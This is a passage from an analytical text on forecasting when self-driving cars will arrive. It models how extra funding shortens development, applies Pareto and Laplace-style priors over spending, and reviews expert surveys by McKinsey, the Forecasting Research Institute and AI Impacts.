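Driving test miles is the easiest step to speed up. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, while a thousand cars would need 15 months. If a car lasts 300,000 miles, the smaller fleet would need about 900 cars in total, including replacements, which is almost as many as the larger fleet. Both fleets would also need the same number of test-driver hours. Finishing ten times sooner therefore costs hardly anything extra, so *e* is close to zero for this step.

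More spending also speeds up simulation, since twice as many computers can run twice as many virtual miles in a day. But those miles cover only the conditions that developers put into the simulator. A million more virtual miles on dry streets would not have prepared Waymo's cars for a flooded road in San Antonio.

Learning from rare events is harder to speed up, because part of it has to happen in order. Suppose engineers must fix forty faults one at a time, because each appears only after the previous one is fixed. If the fleet takes a month to find each fault, and the engineers take a month to fix it and check the repair, the job takes 80 months. A fleet ten times as large would find each fault in about three days, but the job would still take 44 months. With a fleet a hundred times as large, it would take just over 40. Real fleets find many faults at once, so more cars could shorten development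 further than this example suggests, but past some point the engineers' repair time becomes the main limit and adding cars saves little time.

The company could also hire more engineers. That helps if they can work on separate faults, but much less if every repair changes one large learned model that then needs retesting from the beginning. At its mileage in the spring of 2026, Waymo would have needed about sixteen months to confirm that an update was no worse than the previous version. Four times the mileage would cut that to four months, but Waymo would need passengers for the extra cars and permission to run them.

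Rival robotaxi designs serve the same purpose as Nelson's prototypes. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds radar and laser sensors, so the industry finds out sooner which approach works than it would if one company tried them in turn. On this view, some of the money that went into failed companies sped up development for everyone. But thirty companies did not amount to thirty independent attempts, because they hired from the same small group of engineers and many used similar sensors and detailed maps. If each had had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one succeeding would have been 99.9 per cent, and nobody in 2017 had grounds for that much confidence.

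Companies can prepare permit applications in several states at once and hire people to assemble the safety evidence, but they can't pay a regulator to decide sooner. Some approvals also come in sequence. Zoox, for example, needed California's approval as well as the federal one before it could charge for rides in San Francisco. Parallel projects protect an industry against one bad design, but not against an industry-wide freeze like China's halt on licences in 2026, which held up companies that had nothing to do with the failures in Wuhan.

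More spending probably helps least with regaining public trust after a crash. Cruise had one of the largest budgets in the industry, yet it never went back to selling driverless rides in the fourteen months between its 2023 crash and General Motors' withdrawal. Rushing can make such a setback more likely. A fleet that grows tenfold before the software improves will have about ten times as many crashes a month, and one serious crash may be enough to stop the service.

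More spending speeds up expansion to new cities much more than it speeds up development. Once the software works, a company can buy cars, map streets and lease depots in several places at once, as Waymo did when it started service in four cities on one day in February 2026. It still needs each state's permission, and a city with snow or unusual roads may require more development.

A forecaster can allow for these differences by splitting the wait in two. Let *F* be the years that money can't shorten and *W* the years of work that it can. If a sponsor multiplies its annual budget by *m*, the wait becomes

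*T* = *F* + *W* / *m*^(1/(1+*e*)).

Suppose a ten-year wait consists of six years of work, for which *e* = 1, and four years that no amount of spending can shorten. A fourfold budget halves the work to three years and so cuts the wait to seven, whereas the simple formula gives five. If the company keeps spending at the higher rate throughout, it pays 2.8 times as much in total to save 30 per cent of the time. The simple formula would give the same result with *e* at about 2.9.

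The formula treats the fixed years as coming before or after the work. If a company can wait for permits while its engineers work, development takes as long as the longer of the two. It would then take six years at the original budget and four years at four times that budget, because the engineers would finish in three years and wait one more for the permits.

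## Turning a funding level into a probability for each year

How much time a bigger budget saves depends on how much work is left. Nobody knew that for driverless taxis in 2015, and it is still unknown for a car that can drive anywhere. Without knowing it, a forecaster can't calculate a date, but can estimate the chance that the next few billion dollars will be enough, given that the money spent so far was not.

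### A similar chance for each doubling

In a 2014 essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model in which developers solve a problem once their total spending reaches a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The model suits one-off problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, but not huge projects whose cost is easy to estimate, such as giving every child a laptop.

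If we don't know even the order of magnitude of the total spending needed to develop self-driving cars, we have little reason to think it is more likely to be between $1 billion and $2 billion than between $10 billion and $20 billion. Each doubling of total spending therefore has a similar chance of success, even though later doublings cost far more.

To turn this into a formula, suppose that developers have spent *C* dollars without success and that the next dollar has a chance of *a*/*C* of solving the problem. The chance that they have still failed when cumulative spending has grown from *C*₁ to *C*₂ is then

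(*C*₁ / *C*₂)^*a*.

A larger *a* means an easier problem. The probability of success in one doubling is 1 − (1/2)^*a*, which is 50 per cent for *a* = 1, 29 per cent for *a* = 0.5 and 19 per cent for *a* = 0.3. This is a Pareto distribution. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had already used one to forecast when people would be able to tell how far off human-level AI is, according to *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

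Some evidence suggests that progress depends more on how many times funding doubles than on how many dollars are added. In a companion essay on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the US each year has stayed roughly level while research budgets have grown exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. But these are totals for whole fields, where easy and hard problems average out, and a single problem such as driving could behave differently.

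A more direct argument applies to driving. If reliability grows as a power of miles driven, each doubling of the miles multiplies reliability by the same factor. A forecaster who has no idea how reliable the cars must become should give each doubling a similar chance of being the last one needed. The same holds for spending if the cost per mile stays constant.

### Davidson's trials

Davidson (2021) used a related method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard only how much effort went into it each year and that nobody had succeeded yet.

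Such a person would traditionally use Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* trials with no successes, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failed years by 2020, the chance of success is 1 in 66 for the next year and 20 per cent by 2036. But the rule would also have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 per cent in the first ten, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

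Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the chance for the next trial is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*),

where a larger *v* means that the forecaster changes their mind more slowly. Davidson calls *v* the number of virtual successes. Somebody who starts at 1 in 100 and sees 100 failures drops to 1 in 200 if *v* = 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* = 10. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

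The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent when each calendar year was a trial, 8 per cent when a trial was a 1 per cent increase in total researcher-years so far, and 15 per cent when it was a 1 per cent increase in the computing used for the largest AI system. The estimates differ because Davidson expected the number of researchers, and especially the amount of computing, to grow quickly, so that each year would contain more trials. A forecaster who uses spending on self-driving cars makes the same kind of choice.

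The trials in Davidson's method are a convenient way to describe a belief about how much effort the problem needs. Research has no clear-cut "first trial", as a commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, objects, but this makes little difference. Davidson made the trials a hundred times smaller, lowered the chance of success for each to match, and got practically the same results.

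The power law gives every doubling the same chance of success, whereas in Davidson's method, with 1 per cent trials, each failed doubling lowers the estimated chance that the next one will succeed. This difference matters over long periods. For example, if the first trial has a 1 in 300 chance of success and *v* = 1, the chance is 19 per cent for the first doubling, 16 per cent for the second if the first fails, and 14 per cent for the third if both fail.

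Cotton-Barratt offers a version in which the chances rise instead. Suppose a forecaster is sure that five more doublings would be enough and thinks each of them is equally likely to be the last one needed. The next doubling then has a 20 per cent chance of success, and with each failure the chance for the following one rises, to 25, 33, 50 and finally 100 per cent. This only makes sense if the forecaster has a good reason to believe in the upper limit, and it's hard to see what that reason would be for self-driving.

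### Choosing *a*

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, recommend a formula that amounts to *a* = 1. They noticed that Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on the length of a trial. After a decade without an earthquake, the chance of another decade without one is 67 per cent if a trial is a decade, but 52 per cent if a trial is a year. As trials get shorter, the chance of no event approaches *T*/(*T* + *t*), where *T* is the time without an event so far and *t* is the time ahead. With dollars in place of years, this becomes *C*₁/*C*₂.

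Their formula is convenient because it has no parameters to choose, but they warn that it is too optimistic when there were good reasons from the start to expect a long wait. Suppose somebody thought in 2009 that driverless taxis had an even chance of costing more than $10 billion to develop. If we treat each dollar as a trial and set *v* = 1, Davidson's method gives a chance of continued failure of (10 + *C*₁)/(10 + *C*₂) as spending rises from *C*₁ to *C*₂ billion dollars. Raising spending from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion would then have a 9 per cent chance of success, rather than the 50 per cent their formula gives. Raising it from $16 billion to $32 billion would have a 38 per cent chance. The chance of success from each doubling approaches 50 per cent only when spending far exceeds $10 billion.

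Setting *a* to 1 also implies a 90 per cent chance that a tenfold increase in spending will be enough, which is high for a forecaster who doesn't know the order of magnitude of the cost. Cotton-Barratt suggests that a problem is of unknown difficulty if, before work begins, no tenfold range of costs has more than about a 30 per cent chance of containing the cost of solving it. Once work is well under way, the chance for the next tenfold increase should be higher than that, because failures have ruled out lower costs. But 50 per cent, which corresponds to *a* = 0.3, looks easier to defend than 90.

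Past projects could in principle settle the matter. If a proportion *q* of comparable projects succeeded while doubling their spending, then

*a* = −log₂(1 − *q*).

Suppose 20 projects doubled their spending and five succeeded. Then *q* is 25 per cent and *a* is about 0.42. But historians record successes more often than failures. If ten of the failed projects left no record, the forecaster sees five successes in ten, and *a* rises to 1. Davidson had this problem with his list of 11 big scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years, so he lowered his estimate.

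Direct tests of such rules are rare. Measure is unceasing's *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* (2023) lists 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures and the year each was proposed. Laplace's rule implied that mathematicians would very probably solve between 6 and 16 of them in three years. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to self-driving, because the test counts years rather than effort. If effort in mathematics suddenly grew, the forecast would miss for reasons unrelated to how hard the conjectures are.

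The choice of *a* affects the forecast more than anything else in the formula, including the budget. In a hypothetical case, developers have spent $16 billion so far.

| *a* | Total spending for a 50% chance of success | Years to get there at $4 billion a year | Years at $8 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32 billion | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | $64 billion | 12 | 6 |
| 0.3 | $161 billion | 36 | 18 |

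Doubling the budget halves the wait in every row. Lowering *a* from 1 to 0.3 makes the wait nine times as long. Two forecasters who agree on funding can therefore disagree by decades. Because *a* is mostly a matter of judgment, a forecast should always show results for at least two values of *a*.

### From doublings to years

The next doubling of that $16 billion costs another $16 billion, which takes four years at $4 billion a year and two years at $8 billion. Applying the formula to each year separately gives the chance of success in that year if every earlier year has failed. At $4 billion a year, the chances are:

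| Year | Total spent by the end ($ billion) | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| 2 | 24 | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 28 | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| 4 | 32 | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| Any of the four | | 50% | 29% | 19% |

With a level budget of $4 billion a year, the yearly chance of success falls because each $4 billion adds proportionally less to total spending. To keep the chance at 20 per cent with *a* = 1, total spending would have to grow by a quarter every year, which means raising the annual budget from $4 billion to $5 billion and then to $6.25 billion.

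These figures implicitly assume that money replaces time one for one. In the formula, spending $8 billion in one year counts the same as spending $4 billion a year for two years. The studies of weapons and other projects suggest that spending it all in one year would achieve less. Davidson concedes that his researcher-years similarly do not account for any benefit of spreading research over a longer period.

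The simplest correction is to raise each year's spending to a power *b* below one before adding up the years. A year with spending *S* then counts as *S*^*b* of effort, and total effort replaces total spending in the formula. As in the time-cost trade-off, *b* equals 1/(1 + *e*), so it lies between 0.33 and 0.67 for plausible elasticities. At the middle value, *e* = 1, a year's effort is the square root of its spending.

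Suppose developers spent the $16 billion over four years at $4 billion a year. Each year contributed √4 = 2 units of effort, or 8 in total. At $8 billion a year they would add 2.8 units a year, so the next doubling of effort would take 2.8 years. With *a* = 1, raising the budget from $4 billion to $8 billion would lift the chance of success in the first year from 20 per cent to 26 per cent. Without the square-root correction, the doubling would appear to take two years and the chance would appear to rise to 33 per cent.

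With this correction, the timing of past spending also matters. If developers had instead spent the $16 billion at $2 billion a year for eight years, they would have put in 11.3 units of effort. Doubling that effort would take another 5.7 years at $4 billion a year, or four years at $8 billion. The same money buys more effort when it is spent slowly, so a failure after slow spending is a worse sign. A forecaster therefore needs the spending for each year, or at least for each period, as well as the total.

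At *b* = 1, only money counts. At *b* = 0, every year counts the same whatever its budget, which is Davidson's version with calendar years as trials. A forecaster who can't decide between money and time can pick a value in between, but still has to separately add any waits that no budget can shorten.

### A test from the end of 2015

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2015 wanted to know when the public could ride in driverless taxis. Google had spent $1.1 billion by then, and Waymo had probably spent about $5 billion by the time it opened such a service in October 2020. The formula gives the following chances that the service would open by that date.

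| Spending from 2016 to October 2020 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What Waymo probably spent | 78% | 37% |
| The same, with the square-root correction | 61% | 25% |
| Google's earlier average of $157 million a year | 41% | 14% |

The square-root correction treats spending as even within each period, because yearly figures aren't available. The bottom row is the forecast somebody could have made in 2015 by assuming a constant budget. Waymo's spending grew about fivefold, so a forecaster with the right model could still have been badly wrong by misjudging the budget.

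All the figures are for one company. With *a* = 1, using the 30-company total for early 2020 instead would have raised the chance of success by then from 69 to 93 per cent.

The top row shows a higher probability of success under *a* = 1, but this one event is almost no evidence about which value is right. Success at around $5 billion was only about 1.2 times as likely under *a* = 1 as under *a* = 0.3. With *a* = 1, the even-odds point was $2.2 billion, which Waymo probably reached in 2018. With *a* = 0.3, it was about $11 billion, which Waymo seems to have reached by early 2025, judging by its funding rounds. The actual success came between those two dates.

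A car that can drive anywhere is a harder milestone, and it separates the two values of *a* more clearly. Suppose that Waymo has now spent $20 billion, roughly the sum of its spending to early 2020, everything it raised from then until 2024, and a quarter of what it raised in 2026. With *a* = 1, a forecaster in 2015 would have given such a car a 95 per cent chance of existing by now. With *a* = 0.3, the chance would have been 58 per cent. The fact that the car still doesn't exist is therefore about seven or eight times as likely with *a* = 0.3 as with *a* = 1. This comparison overstates the case for the lower value, though, because Waymo spent much of the money on vehicles and depots and was never trying to build a car without a service area.

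Both milestones have the same spending and use the same formula. Unless the forecaster picks a separate *a* for each, a driverless taxi in suburban Phoenix and a car that can drive itself on every road on Earth get the same probability in the same year. A forecaster with only spending data in 2015 would have had to rely on judgment alone to distinguish them.

### Does the money cause the progress?

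Waymo's budget grew partly because its cars were improving, and progress also attracts funding in AI research. Muehlhauser, in a 2016 review of AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a "virtuous cycle" in which small improvements become worth large sums and attract more investment. Davidson also acknowledges that his models don't account for fast growth in a field being evidence of how well the earlier research went.

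How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose that investors double a company's budget only after a promising test. Companies that pass the test have a 60 per cent chance of success and the others have 10 per cent, and the extra money changes neither. Somebody who only wants to know which companies will succeed can still learn a lot from the budgets. The formula may even understate the better-funded companies' chances, because it counts the larger budget as more effort and leaves out the test result. But if a government doubled the budget of a company that had failed the test, the company's chance of success would still be 10 per cent. Forecasters can fairly use spending to predict when self-driving cars will arrive, provided they don't use the same numbers to claim that extra funding would bring the date forward.

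Duplicated work is less of a problem than it looks, because the formula depends only on the ratio of later to earlier spending. If half of all spending duplicates other work, an increase in total spending from $16 billion to $32 billion raises useful spending from $8 billion to $16 billion, which is still one doubling.

The forecast goes wrong when the share of duplicated work changes. If a quarter of the first $16 billion was duplicated and three-quarters of the next $16 billion is, total useful spending grows only from $12 billion to $16 billion. With *a* = 1, the chance of success while the second $16 billion is spent is then 25 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent it would be if the share had stayed the same. Duplication could well rise like this when a field becomes fashionable and many new companies begin by repeating what the leaders have done.

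### When the current method can't get there

The power law implies that enough money always solves the problem. But Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems turn out to be impossible, and others may be impossible with the method people are using. Davidson accounts for this by assigning some probability to the problem never being solved, and raising that probability as failures accumulate.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that no amount of spending on the current approach will produce a car that can drive anywhere. After two more failed doublings with *a* = 0.5, that chance rises to 18 per cent, and the next doubling has a 24 per cent chance of success instead of 29 per cent. The adjustment is small at first, but it keeps the long-run forecast below 100 per cent however much anyone spends.

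When a method fails, it's often hard to tell whether the method is unsound or the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can spend resources to think up new approaches but doesn't know which are sound or how hard the problem is. Suppose, for illustration, that an approach has a 50 per cent chance of being sound and the problem has a 50 per cent chance of being hard. A sound approach has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding within a year if the problem is easy and a 20 per cent chance if it is hard. One failed year lowers the chance that the approach is sound to 33 per cent and raises the chance that the problem is hard to 60 per cent. Because the problem is now more likely to be hard, every other approach is also less likely to succeed within a year.

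Wu shows that when solvers don't know how hard a problem is, their best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones. If they knew, they would never go back. It is therefore risky for a forecaster to write off all the money spent on an approach that developers have dropped, since they may return to it and what they learned about the problem still applies.

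When the method changes, as in the move from hand-written rules to learned models, forecasters have to decide when to start counting. Suppose only $4 billion of the $16 billion was useful for the new method. At $4 billion a year, the next doubling would then take one year instead of four, and with *a* = 1 the chance of success in that year would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. Davidson's estimates also rise when he starts counting later, from 9 to 12 per cent in his high case for calendar years.

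Restarting the count can be reasonable after a real change in method, but it drops most of the failures and leaves the kind of short record that Sevilla and Erdil warn about. A forecaster who restarts the count should also lower *a*, or use Davidson's version and state how much money the new method seemed likely to need at the outset. Otherwise every announcement of a new approach would make success look imminent.

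## Asking experts for dates and costs

Choosing *a* means judging how much money it will take to develop self-driving cars, and the obvious people to ask are those developing them. Most expert surveys cover only when a technology will arrive. McKinsey asked people in the self-driving industry for both a date and a cost in 2021, 2023 and 2025, so its surveys can show whether the cost estimates change along with the dates.

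### McKinsey's three surveys

McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* covers the first survey, of 75 executives at car makers, suppliers, transport companies and software firms. They expected robotaxis to roll out on a large scale in 2026 or later, with China and the United States in the lead. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* covers the second survey, from summer 2023, and its *Where to next?* covers the third, which had 91 respondents.

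| Survey | Large-scale robotaxis | Years to go | Estimated cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | 5 or more | $0.6–1.5 billion for early Level 4 uses, up to five times that for robotaxis | Developing hardware and software, and testing them |
| 2023 | 2030 or 2029 | 7 or 6 | Over $5 billion for robotaxis | Everything until the first commercial launch |
| 2025 | 2030 | 5 | Over $3 billion for robotaxis | Software alone, until it is ready for the market |

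Large-scale robotaxis were at least five years away in 2021 and still five years away in 2025.

McKinsey has given two dates for when respondents to its 2023 survey expected robotaxis to be available at a large scale. In 2023 it wrote "by 2030", but two years later it wrote that respondents now expected 2030 rather than 2029. The dates agree if "by 2030" meant before 2030 begins, as it could. 2029 also fits better with McKinsey's remark in 2023 that expected dates had moved two to three years later on average. Depending on which date is right, the expected date slipped by a year between the last two surveys or didn't slip at all.

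None of these dates is very exact. "2026 or later" has no upper limit, and "large scale" could mean a thousand cars or a hundred thousand. The white paper behind Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives a more concrete forecast of large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035. People could still disagree about which cities count. Waymo's 15 services and the 30 cities where Baidu operates already add up to 45, but Baidu is still testing in some of those cities.

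The costs are harder to compare than the dates. The later figure of $3 billion covers only software, so the drop from $5 billion doesn't mean that robotaxis became cheaper. McKinsey reports that the robotaxi estimate rose slightly. McKinsey also wrote that the estimate had doubled from 2021 to 2023, which would put the 2021 figure at about $2.5 billion. But five times the 2021 range for early uses is $3 billion to $7.5 billion, so the published range is consistent with anything from a rise of two-thirds to a fall of a third. The doubling is probably the better guide, because McKinsey had the individual answers.

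The executives' first estimate may already have been too low when they gave it. Waymo had probably spent between $4 billion and $6 billion by October 2020, when it opened driverless rides to the public. Cruise followed Waymo and spent more, over $10 billion. The 2023 estimate of $5 billion is close to Waymo's spending three years earlier, so respondents seem to have learned the cost of a first launch after a company had paid it.

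The cost and the date are also for different milestones. The $5 billion is the cost of getting a company to its first commercial launch, while the date is for large-scale service. Waymo passed the first milestone years ago and raised $21 billion in 2026, mainly to reach the second. Dividing McKinsey's cost by its years to go would therefore not give the yearly spending needed to reach either milestone.

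### When the wait and the bill both grow

Between 2021 and 2023, the respondents' forecast date moved later and their cost estimate rose. If companies had simply chosen to go slower, the estimate would more likely have fallen, because the time-cost trade-off usually makes a slower project cheaper. McKinsey suggests that scarce capital, along with technical obstacles, may have caused some of the delay. Scarce capital could explain the later date, but probably not a doubling of the estimated cost.

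Suppose that in 2021 a company plans to spend $2.5 billion evenly over five years. By 2023 it has spent $1 billion and should have three years and $1.5 billion to go. Instead, it now expects to need another six years and $4 billion, for a total of $5 billion. After two years of work, it expects to need more time and money to finish than it did at the start.

The trade-off formula, *C* = *k* × *T*^(−*e*), shows how much harder the job now looks. The company's total cost has doubled and its total time has grown from five years to eight, so the difficulty *k* has grown by a factor of 2 × 1.6^*e*. This factor is 2.5 for *e* = 0.5, 3.2 for *e* = 1 and 5.1 for *e* = 2.

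Overheads could explain some of this increase. If all of the company's $0.5 billion in yearly spending went on overheads, three extra years would add $1.5 billion, whatever caused the delay. That would leave $1 billion of the increase unexplained.

When experts push back their dates and raise their cost estimates together, a forecaster should take it as a sign that they don't yet know how much work is left. The forecaster should widen the range of dates, mostly on the late side, but shouldn't move the date once for the delay and again for the higher cost, because both revisions probably reflect the same bad news.

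In the 2025 survey, the expected dates for robotaxis slipped by a year at most and their estimated costs rose only slightly. For driverless trucks, the expected date moved from 2031 to 2032 and the estimated cost rose by 50 to 60 per cent. McKinsey attributes the difference to experience, since companies are already expanding robotaxi services and know more about what work remains. That seems right, and it suggests that estimates for trucks will keep changing until a company runs driverless trucks commercially on a large scale.

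Respondents also gave reasons for the wait, some of which money can do little about. In both 2021 and 2023, about 60 per cent named regulation as the main bottleneck, while the share naming technology rose from 26 to 32 per cent. In 2025, they put high costs first when asked about difficulties in development.

They were more hopeful about a change in method. In 2025, 32 per cent thought that end-to-end learning, in which one large model does the driving, would cut development costs by 10 to 20 per cent, and another 35 per cent expected a bigger saving. A 20 per cent saving would reduce the cost of software from $3 billion to $2.4 billion, which is small compared with the doubling of the total between the first two surveys. Fewer than one in ten expected such a model to dominate on its own above Level 3. Most expected companies to combine it with conventional software that checks its decisions.

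### A panel's forecast for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the trouble with "large scale" by asking for a percentage. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel of 339 AI specialists from universities, companies and policy organisations. The institute puts the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. In summer 2025 it asked what share of American ride-hailing trips Level 4 cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. The share at the end of 2024 was about 0.27 per cent.

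| Group | Median for 2027 | Median for 2030 | Middle half of the group's 2030 answers | Typical member's own range for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% | 10–40% | 8–35% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% | 3–25% | 4–20% |
| Public | 5% | 12% | 5–29% | 5–20% |

The fourth column shows how far members of a group disagreed. The last column shows how unsure a typical member was, as a range that the member thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer. Across the panel's questions, disagreement and personal doubt contributed about equally to the total spread, and a summary that says only "experts expect 20 per cent" leaves out both.

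The gap between the experts' 20 per cent and the superforecasters' 8 comes entirely from the first three years. The experts' forecast of 7 per cent in 2027 requires the share to triple every year. After that, they expected growth to slow to about 42 per cent a year. The superforecasters expected the share to double each year until 2027 and then grow by 59 per cent a year, faster than the experts' rate for the same period.

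So far, the superforecasters' forecast for 2027 looks closer than the experts'. If Americans take about 14 million ride-hailing trips a day, as one panellist's figures imply, the experts' 7 per cent is roughly a million trips. Waymo was providing about 70,000 a day in May 2026, so robotaxi trips would have to grow fourteenfold by the end of 2027 to reach that figure, and fourfold to reach the superforecasters' 2 per cent. Waymo took about two years to grow tenfold, so the experts' figure now looks very hard to reach.

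The same panellist's reasoning shows why it helps to collect explanations along with numbers. The panellist started with Waymo's planned fleet of 3,500 cars in 2026, assumed it would grow 2.3-fold a year to 104,000 by the end of 2030, and arrived at 18 per cent of all rides. The fleet plan was sound, since Waymo had nearly 4,000 vehicles by October 2026. But at the panellist's assumed rate of 13.6 rides per car per day, 104,000 cars would provide 1.4 million rides a day, not the 2.5 million in the calculation. Correcting the error lowers the share to about 10 per cent.

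Much of the disagreement was about what happens when a company enters a new city. Optimists expected more driving to yield more data, which would make the cars safer and the next city easier to enter. One sceptic argued that Waymo has to adapt its system to each region, down to individual intersections, so growth would be closer to linear than exponential. Waymo has since grown from six metropolitan areas in early February 2026 to 15 services by October, which is evidence against linear growth. But most of the new cities are warm, so the expansion does little to answer another common objection, that the cars have not yet been shown to work well in ice and snow.

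Panellists also disagreed about money. Some thought Tesla could expand quickly because it already mass-produces the cars. Others pointed out that a Waymo ride cost 30 to 40 per cent more than one with Uber or Lyft, and that the cars still need supervision and spend time off the road.

By the middle of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated its robotaxi question, but in April and May it did repeat one about AI's overall effect on society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations since the previous summer, the superforecasters by about twice as much. The new answers don't show whether they would also raise their expectations for robotaxis.

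### How one superforecaster reached 17.3 per cent

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also helped write the panel's report, explained his robotaxi forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He began with the question's wording, checking what counts as ride-hailing and whether SAE might change its definition of Level 4 before 2030, which would alter the answer even if the cars stayed the same. He decided a change to the definition was unlikely.

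He then checked the starting figure of 0.27 per cent. It covered only Waymo, which publishes a lot about its rides, but the final count would also have to include Tesla and other companies that might publish less. A forecaster could correctly predict the number of rides and still lose because nobody could verify the total.

Next he read up on Waymo's history and on how other technologies spread. Many follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end, and he judged that robotaxis were near the beginning of the steep part. Waymo's figures and an analysis by Goldman Sachs suggested that the share was doubling every year. Three doublings from 0.27 per cent give 2.2 per cent in 2027, and six give 17.3 per cent in 2030. He used these two figures as his final medians, without adjusting the trend.

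Before settling on his forecast, he imagined that it had failed and asked himself why, an exercise called a pre-mortem. It could be too low if regulators were relaxed and Tesla turned many cars already on the road into robotaxis, or too high if a crash led to a regulatory backlash. Under steady doubling, a single year without growth would halve the 2030 figure to 8.6 per cent. That is close to the superforecasters' median of 8 per cent, so they could have shared Mayland's view of the trend but allowed for one bad year.

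Mayland suspected that the experts gave a higher figure for 2027 because they assumed that fast progress in AI would soon show up on the roads. He compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies still have to expand city by city and deal with each set of rules. His explanation fits the evidence so far, but his own 2030 forecast of 17.3 per cent is less consistent with it. That forecast is much closer to the experts' median than to his fellow superforecasters', and it does not allow for the delays he described.

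### Truck drivers and halved budgets

The research group AI Impacts surveys a wider range of people who publish AI research, few of whom build cars. In 2016 it asked them when machines would be able to do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than a person, whether or not anyone used them for it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 352 respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2027.

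That date is now a few weeks away, and McKinsey's respondents in 2025 expected fully autonomous trucking to become viable only by 2032. The researchers may turn out to be about five years too early, but they gave only even odds of arrival by that date, so one miss wouldn't prove them badly calibrated.

Respondents agreed more about trucks than about most jobs. Those who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10.2 years, and those who had studied in North America gave 10.6. For shop assistants, the medians were 10.0 and 20.2 years. Perhaps everyone had seen the same self-driving prototypes by 2016. If so, their agreement reflects shared evidence and shouldn't count as several independent opinions.

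In later surveys, researchers' dates for AI in general moved earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when some of the same people answered again in 2019, they expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that between 2022 and 2023 the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11. The date by which researchers gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But McKinsey's dates for self-driving moved two to three years later between 2021 and 2023, so a forecaster can't assume that earlier dates for AI in general mean earlier dates for driverless cars.

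The 2023 survey also included a question that bears directly on funding. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that the previous decade had seen only half as much of one input, such as funding, researchers' effort or work on training data, and to estimate how much less progress AI would have made. An answer about funding converts directly into an elasticity. If halving the money would have cost a fraction *x* of the progress, then

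1 − *x* = (1/2)^(1/(1+*e*)).

An answer of 30 per cent implies that *e* is about 0.9 and that doubling the budget would shorten a ten-year project to seven years. An answer of 20 per cent implies that *e* is about 2.1 and that the project would take eight years. For self-driving, the range of *e* that seems reasonable is 0.5 to 2, which corresponds to answers from 37 down to 21 per cent.

Respondents thought every input had mattered a good deal. They expected the biggest loss from a slower fall in the price of computing, and the smallest from halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms. Computing may have ranked first because the surveyors halved its fall in price on a logarithmic scale. If computing had become 100 times cheaper, respondents had to imagine it becoming only 10 times cheaper, a much bigger loss than half the researchers' effort.

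The answers also varied widely, and suspiciously many people said 0 or 100 per cent. An answer of 0 per cent means that the missing half made no difference, while 100 per cent means that the remaining half would have achieved nothing. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for researchers and computers, so a forecaster can't add the separate losses together.

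*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports answers to the opposite question, about how much unlimited computing would speed up AI research. About 51 per cent of the experts thought the pace would at least double. The others presumably expected a smaller speedup. Doubling the pace halves the wait, so anyone who expected less than that implicitly believed that more than half of the wait consists of work that more computing can't speed up.

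Both questions were about AI in general. A survey about self-driving cars could ask engineers when driverless rides would have opened to the public if Waymo had received half its actual budget from 2009 on. Engineers know that project's history, so their estimates would at least start from a real schedule and change only one thing about it.

### Choosing the experts and the wording

Industry executives see budgets and test results that outsiders don't, but many of them also have something to sell. In McKinsey's 2021 survey, people at start-ups expected Level 4 highway driving in private cars sooner than people at established companies did. Overall, respondents thought it would be possible by 2024 or 2025, but no car maker was selling it by then. Start-ups need investors to believe in an early date, while an established car maker may prefer a late one that leaves time to catch up, so it's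 better to report the two groups separately than to average them. A forecaster should also check which companies have closed between surveys, because losing their answers can change the average even if nobody's opinion has changed.

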